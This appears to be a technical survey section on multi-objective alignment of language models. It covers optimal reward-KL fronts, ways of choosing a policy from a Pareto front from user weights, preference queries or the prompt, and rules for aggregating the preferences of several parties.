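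### How far the measured fronts are from the best possible

The best measured front may still be far from the true one. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average reward any policy could reach at a given KL divergence from the reference model. They tested Pythia-1B on summaries and Zephyr-7B on safety, each with one reward. PPO and GRPO stayed well below the limit at every divergence, even after an extensive search for good settings. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, came close to the limit throughout but takes much more computation per answer.

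MAESTRO trains with PPO, and LambdaMix trains with a variant of GRPO. If these algorithms fall far short of the reward they could reach, a method can improve its whole front just by training more effectively, without handling the trade-off between rewards better.

The calculation needs no training, because the formula for the best policy shows how to reweight samples from the reference model. It also extends naturally to a weighted sum of several rewards. Draw responses y₁, …, y_m from the reference model and write s(y) for a response's weighted reward. The average score of the ideal policy π_w on reward i is then approximately

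[rᵢ(y₁) · exp(s(y₁)/β) + … + rᵢ(y_m) · exp(s(y_m)/β)] / [exp(s(y₁)/β) + … + exp(s(y_m)/β)]

Repeating this calculation for each weighting and averaging over prompts would trace the front of the ideal policies for that β, against which every method could be compared. In the experiments with one reward, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were typically enough, although small values of β required more.

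Even this standard would be only as good as the reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the same error in a reward model can do more damage as β falls, because the formula divides the error by β and then takes the exponential. Lowering β is also the simplest way to widen a front, so the widest fronts may have the least trustworthy scores.

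## Choosing one policy from the front

A developer can use a Pareto front to discard dominated policies, but choosing among the rest depends on how much each reward matters and to whom, which can't be determined from the reward models. A person choosing alone can state preference weights, test candidate policies on examples or answer a few comparisons. Some methods guess the weights from the prompt. People with different priorities need a rule for choosing a shared policy, unless each can have their own.

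### Weights that a person states

The most direct method uses the user's weights as given. Lee and colleagues write them into the prompt and use the system message to instruct the model to favor the objective with the higher weight when objectives conflict. *MATO* (2026), which steers a model during decoding, lists each preference with the user's initial weight in a prompt that stays fixed throughout generation.

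In a rewarded soup, the user's preference weights w can serve as the mixing coefficients λ, although the best λ can differ from w when the rewards fall off at different rates. The alternative is to try many values of λ on validation data and keep the best. Rame and colleagues tested both options on captioning models trained for BLEU and ROUGE, taking each user's goal to be a weighted sum of the two rewards. Across a range of preference weights, setting λ = w and choosing λ on a separate set of images both came close to optimal.

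Validation is more useful when the experts are imperfect. In the image-generation experiment, one expert trained on a scorer called ava and the other on one called cafe. Mixing 10 or 20 percent of the cafe expert into the ava expert raised the ava score. Someone who cared only about ava and set λ = w would use the ava expert alone and miss this improvement. Validation can also select for a goal that is not a weighted sum of the training rewards. When Rame and colleagues scored the captioning mixtures on measures that neither expert had trained on, mixtures did better than either expert.

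The difficulty is scoring the candidates on the person's behalf. In captioning, a formula did this, but someone choosing among eleven versions of an assistant, with 20 test questions each, would have to read 220 answers.

### Learning from a few comparisons

Comparing two responses is easier than choosing a number, and a well-chosen pair can reveal a lot. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, introduce UserAlign, which finds a response that suits one person. It assumes that the person's liking for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, with unknown weights θ:

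1. Generate a pool of varied responses to the question and compute each one's features.
2. Estimate θ from the answers so far, and take the response that scores highest as the current favorite.
3. Among all values of θ that fit the answers, find the one under which some other response beats the favorite by the most.
4. If even that lead is negligible, return the favorite. Otherwise, ask the person to compare the two responses, discard every θ that disagrees with the answer, and go back to step 2.

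Step 4 treats every answer as correct, so one careless choice can permanently rule out the right θ. A version that allows for mistakes comes with a guarantee but narrows down θ much more slowly. In simulations, Step 4 gave better results than this version for the same number of questions, even when the simulated users chose with Bradley–Terry randomness.

Pădurean and colleagues also recruited 960 people online. The participants compared either generated images or written answers to questions about food, then judged whether the selected result beat the model's default. The table shows how often the selected result won when participants followed their own tastes. The second row shows the results for the same number of comparisons with randomly chosen pairs.

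| Method | Food, 5 comparisons | Food, 10 comparisons | Images, 10 comparisons | Images, 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |
| Random pairs | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| Random response, no comparisons | 43.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.3% |

Most of the gain comes from asking users to compare pairs at all, even random ones. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so UserAlign's advantage over random pairs is probably real for food but could be noise for images. The advantage was clearer when participants played an assigned character, with UserAlign reaching 89 percent on food and 90 percent on images.

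UserAlign picks a response to one question and starts again for the next, so it doesn't choose a policy. But the same procedure could choose one if the features were the reward models' scores, because θ would then be proportional to the preference weights. Someone who prefers a response that is 1 point more helpful but 2 points less harmless must put more than 2/3 of the weight on helpfulness. With two rewards, comparing a pair of responses whose threshold is in the middle of the remaining range of weights halves that range, so five consistent answers narrow the weight to an interval about 0.03 wide. In a simulation close to this setup, GPT-4o rated meal suggestions on two scales, spicy and plant-based, and UserAlign found good matches for simulated diners after few questions.

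Real choices would be harder to interpret. Someone might prefer the more helpful response for its friendly tone, which neither reward measures, and the procedure would record this as a preference for helpfulness.

### Guessing the weights from the prompt

*Preference Orchestrator* asks the user for nothing. A small network reads the prompt and predicts the weights. To train it, the method takes the response that annotators preferred for each prompt, scores it with every reward model and converts the scores into target weights:

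wᵢ = exp(rᵢ / τ) / (exp(r₁ / τ) + … + exp(rₙ / τ))

The number τ sets how strongly the highest score dominates. The reasoning is that annotators preferred the response because it balanced the qualities well, so its scores should indicate the right balance.

However, a high score doesn't show that a quality mattered. Any sensible answer about the boiling point of water is harmless, and a scorer that rates it highly for harmlessness will pull the weights toward harmlessness even though sensible answers don't differ in that quality. The targets also depend on each scorer's arbitrary zero. With τ = 1, scores of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Adding one point to every harmlessness score makes the weights equal without changing any choice the scorer predicts. The score gaps between the preferred and rejected responses would be a better guide, because added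 constants cancel and a quality on which the two responses tie has a gap of zero.

Two kinds of test support the method. In the first, the researchers set the weights by hand and measured the resulting fronts, which doesn't test whether predicted weights can replace a user's choice. In the second, they trained Qwen-2.5-7B on four rewards and had GPT-4o judge its answers on general benchmarks. The model won 63.5 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard with predicted weights and 44.2 percent with equal weights. But training on a single reward reached 55.3 percent, so equal weights were a weak baseline. The paper also presents a proof that predicted weights beat fixed ones, but it assumes the targets are the true best weights. As printed, it also gives a lower bound on the shortfall of the predicted weights, while the claim requires an upper bound.

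In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu and colleagues train the weight network and the policy together. The policy generates responses using the predicted weights, and the method keeps the 70 percent with the highest scores. It then trains the policy to reproduce these responses, and trains the network to output weights that make them more likely, with the formula above as only a loose guide. In an ablation, taking the training weights directly from the reward scores gave worse results than using random weights, which is evidence against the formula as a source of weights. *Preference Orchestrator* did beat a version of Rewards-in-Context with random targets, but it also changed the prompt's contents, so that comparison doesn't isolate the formula's effect.

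A weakness of joint training is that weights that are easy for a policy to follow may not be the ones a user wants. Xu and colleagues also set the weights by hand to evaluate the final policy on 2,000 prompts per task. According to Karouzos and Aletras, self-guided alignment, another 2026 method, also infers preferences from prompts.

All of these networks give the same weights to two people who type the same prompt, and better training can't change that. The prompt can show that a question about medication calls for caution, but it rarely shows how much caution the user wants. Guessed weights are therefore more suitable as defaults than as a replacement for asking the user.

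### One policy for a group

Suppose two parties have to share a policy, and each is represented by one reward model. A developer has five new candidates, A to E. Three common rules are to choose the policy with the largest sum, the largest minimum or the largest product of the two scores. The last three columns show the same calculations with the second party's scores tripled, and each winner is in bold.

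| Policy | Scores | Sum | Minimum | Product | Sum, tripled | Minimum, tripled | Product, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.270 |
| B | 0.8, 0.5 | **1.30** | 0.50 | **0.400** | 2.30 | **0.80** | **1.200** |
| C | 0.6, 0.64 | 1.24 | **0.60** | 0.384 | 2.52 | 0.60 | 1.152 |
| D | 0.4, 0.75 | 1.15 | 0.40 | 0.300 | 2.65 | 0.40 | 0.900 |
| E | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.090 | **2.80** | 0.10 | 0.270 |

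None of these policies dominates another, and all five are supported points, so each maximizes some weighted sum. Maximizing the sum picks the policy with the greatest total benefit, even if one party gets little of it. Maximizing the minimum picks the policy whose worst-off party does best. The product falls between them, because it rewards large gains but drops to zero when either party gets nothing.

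Tripling the second party's scores doesn't change its preferences, but the policy with the highest sum changes from B to E, that party's favorite. Equal weights on the new scale are equivalent to giving the second party three quarters of the weight on the old one. The policy with the highest minimum changes from C to B, which is worse for the second party, because that party now appears better off. A party that could set its own scale would therefore exaggerate its scores under the sum and understate them under the minimum. B still has the highest product, because tripling one party's scores triples every product.

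Reward models make this a practical problem, because their scales don't show how much each group cares.

Multiplying the scores avoids comparing their scales but requires a zero point for each. This is the Nash bargaining rule, which measures each party's gain over what it would get without an agreement. The table sets that fallback at zero for both parties. If the second party's fallback is 0.1 instead, B's product is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.320 and C's is 0.6 × 0.54 = 0.324, so the rule picks C over B. A reward model has no such zero point, because adding a constant to its scores leaves its predictions unchanged.

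One reasonable fallback is the reference model's average score, which is what each party gets if nobody fine-tunes the model. Subtracting it also removes the arbitrary constant. The developer must then exclude any policy that leaves a party below its fallback, since two losses would multiply to a positive number. This fallback favors a party that the reference model already serves well, because that party's fallback is higher and, as the move from B to C shows, a higher fallback gets it a better deal.

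Another remedy rescales each party's scores so that its worst policy gets 0 and its best gets 1. This fixes both the scale and the zero, but the result depends on which policies are available. On the rescaled scores, the three rules pick the same winners as in the untripled columns. If the developer removes A, which no rule had picked, B becomes the second party's worst policy. After rescaling again, the sum picks C, and the minimum and the product pick D.

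### Ranks instead of scores

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, use voting rules because of the scale problem, since these rules need only each party's ranking of the policies. They point out that even someone who watched a party behave optimally forever couldn't tell its reward function from a rescaled copy.

When two parties rank only the policies on a front, their rankings don't help choose one. Moving along the front helps one party and hurts the other, so their rankings are exact opposites. With five policies under Borda count, for example, each party gives 4 points to its favorite, 3 to the next, and so on down to 0, so every policy gets a total of 4 points.

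Alamdari and colleagues rank each policy against every possible policy instead. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes the set of all policies a geometric shape with a volume. A party's rank for a policy is the fraction of that volume it likes no better. A rank of 0.9 means that the policy is at least as good for that party as 90 percent of all policies. Multiplying a party's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change this fraction. Several voting rules then carry over:

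| Rule | What it selects |
|---|---|
| Max-quantile | The policy whose lowest rank is as high as possible |
| Borda count | The policy with the highest total rank |
| Approval | The policy that the most parties rank above a set level |
| Proportional veto core | A policy that no coalition can block, where a share of the parties can veto the same share of the policies |

The algorithm finds a policy in the veto core by having each of n parties in turn remove its least favorite part of the space, about 1/n of the total volume, and then picking a policy from what remains. Under this rule, a coalition of 60 percent of the parties can block a policy if more than 40 percent of the space consists of policies they all prefer to it.

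The max-quantile rule comes with a guarantee. Some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, about 37 percent, for every party, however many parties there are and however much they disagree. With three possible responses and three parties who each object to a different one, giving each response a third of the time earns a rank of 4/9 from everyone, and no policy can do better for all three. (The paper's own example has each party favor a different response, which allows a rank of 5/9 and so doesn't show that the bound is tight.)

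Some of the rules are hard to compute. If the rank required for approval is at most 1/e, some policy satisfies everyone and is easy to find. If the required rank is above 7/8, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. Alamdari and colleagues used standard optimization software, which was practical for small problems.

The researchers tested the rules in a simulation where an inspector can check one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five parties cared about a different warehouse, and the parties' penalties for incidents differed widely in scale. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is zero when everyone does equally well. Maximizing the sum gave 0.44 and came close to ignoring one party. Maximizing the minimum gave 0.29, and Borda count and max-quantile both gave about 0.02.

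This result confirms that arbitrary reward scales are harmful, but it is weaker evidence for ranks in particular. The researchers rescaled each party's outcomes from 0 to 1 before measuring inequality, but applied the sum and minimum rules to the raw rewards. Applying those rules to rescaled rewards would show whether ranks have any benefit beyond putting rewards on a common scale.

Nobody could measure the volume of all policies for a language model, and most of those policies would produce gibberish. A workable substitute is to rank a response against samples from the reference model. MAESTRO, the method of Lee and colleagues, does something similar during training by converting each score into an approximate rank within a batch. Ranks against reference samples would depend on what the reference model tends to write. Ranks also discard how strongly a party feels. If one group finds an answer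 slightly dull and another finds it dangerous, both might put it in the bottom tenth, and a voting rule would treat the complaints alike.

### Building the choice into training or decoding

A developer can also apply a rule while the model trains or generates text, without tracing a front first. Robust multi-objective decoding, a method from Son and colleagues, steers a model during generation toward the policy that does best under the worst weighting:

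maximize over π, minimize over w: E[w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

For any given policy, the worst weighting puts its weight on the lowest average reward, so this is the minimum rule with a KL penalty. For fixed weights, the best achievable value is β · log Z_w(x), with Z_w(x) computed from the unmodified rewards. This value is convex in w, so finding the worst weights is a convex minimization problem, and π_w at those weights is the solution. Under this policy, all rewards with nonzero weight have the same average.

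Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model, and each party scores its favorite 1 and the other 0. Robust decoding then picks each response half the time. If the second party's scores double, the first party's favorite appears two thirds of the time at β = 0.5, because both parties' average scores then equal 2/3. Like the minimum rule, robust decoding puts a party at a disadvantage when its scores are on a larger scale. The parties' scores also need a common zero, since adding a constant to one party's scores makes that party look better off.

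*Beyond Compromise* takes nearly the opposite approach in Pareto-Lenient Consensus, which sometimes discounts the party that loses. The developer still supplies preference weights. During PPO training, the method estimates for each token and each reward an advantage, meaning how much better than expected the result is. If reward k has a negative advantage and the others have a combined surplus S of zero or more, the method multiplies k's objection by

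m = 2σ(−S / τ)

With no surplus, m = 1 and the objection has its full weight. As the surplus grows, m falls toward zero. The paper argues that training on an ordinary weighted sum gets stuck at poor compromises, and that tolerating a temporary loss on one reward lets training reach better policies.

The discount depends on how much the other rewards gain, not on how much reward k loses. For example, with equal weights and τ = 1, a token with an advantage of +2 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness has a weighted sum of −0.5, so ordinary training would make it less likely. The method shrinks the harmlessness term to 24 percent of its size, which raises the total to +0.64 and makes the token more likely. A developer worried about rare but serious harms would want the token to become less likely.

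The theory also doesn't distinguish poor compromises from good ones. It defines a trap as a point where the weighted gradients cancel but the other rewards could still rise at one reward's expense. With two conflicting rewards, every point in the interior of the Pareto front meets this definition, because each reward could still rise if the other fell.

The method nevertheless did well in its main test, on Llama-3.1-8B with equal weights. It scored 1.93 for helpfulness and 0.18 for harmlessness, against 1.72 and −0.33 for GAPO, and it also beat rewarded soups and Rewards-in-Context on both rewards. Using DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge gave the same ranking. The test did not include ordinary training on the weighted sum as a baseline, so it does not show that the discount itself helps.

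### Who should choose

When people disagree, a shared policy always gives at least one of them less than their favorite policy would. In the five-policy example, the best total from one policy is 1.3, but the total would be 1.8 if each party could use its own favorite. Rewarded soups and conditioned policies can provide these separate policies with little extra training compute, so the case for a single policy needs a reason other than saving compute.

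Rame and colleagues argue for choosing a policy after training, so that people can see the available trade-offs before they choose and others can see what they chose. In their view, a model trained toward a consensus tends to represent marginalized groups unfairly, and in practice it often reflects the researchers who designed the study. Their wider aim is to limit the cultural influence of a few individuals.

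Choosing later shifts some power away from the developer, who still decides which rewards exist, how to scale them and which setting is the default. Many users will never change that default. The method also affects how visible the choice is. Someone who sets a slider to 80 percent knows what they asked for and can undo it, but when a hidden network sets the weights, the user doesn't know that a choice took place. Showing people the inferred weights and letting them edit them would fix most of this visibility problem. Pădurean and colleagues also call for transparency about how systems collect and use preferences.

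The main worry about giving each user a separate policy is that people will get more of what they already believe. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that personalization could reinforce biases, narrow the information people see and worsen political polarization. The risk depends on the rewards. Letting people choose shorter or funnier answers carries little risk, while rewarding agreement with one political group would carry a lot. A single policy also has a bias, which it applies to every user. None of the experiments described here measured changes in people's opinions, so they provide no direct evidence for either side.

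Another objection to letting users choose the weights is that their choices can harm people outside the conversation. A user who lowers the weight on harmlessness might get instructions for hurting someone who had no say in the weights. Personal choice is easiest to defend when the user bears the consequences, but a rule for group decisions is more appropriate when others bear them, because they are then parties to the decision too. Alamdari and colleagues mention two attempts to involve the public in such decisions, OpenAI's program on democratic inputs to AI and Meta's citizens' assembly on AI governance.

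Rame and colleagues favor "personalization within bounds", in which experts trained on diverse, carefully inspected rewards set the limits. Inspecting the rewards is not enough, because the possible soups of acceptable experts still include each extreme, and coefficients outside the range from 0 to 1 go beyond those extremes. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful output before deployment and restricting them where needed.

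A minimum harmlessness score restricts the choice of policy more directly than a minimum weight on harmlessness, which is unreliable because the same weight gives different behavior when a reward's scale changes. In the five-policy example, requiring a score of at least 0.5 for the second party removes A and leaves the first party free to choose B. However, the score is an average over prompts, so a policy can meet the minimum while answering a few dangerous requests in full. The developer would have to test those requests separately, at closely spaced settings, because a model can switch from refusing to answering between adjacent settings.
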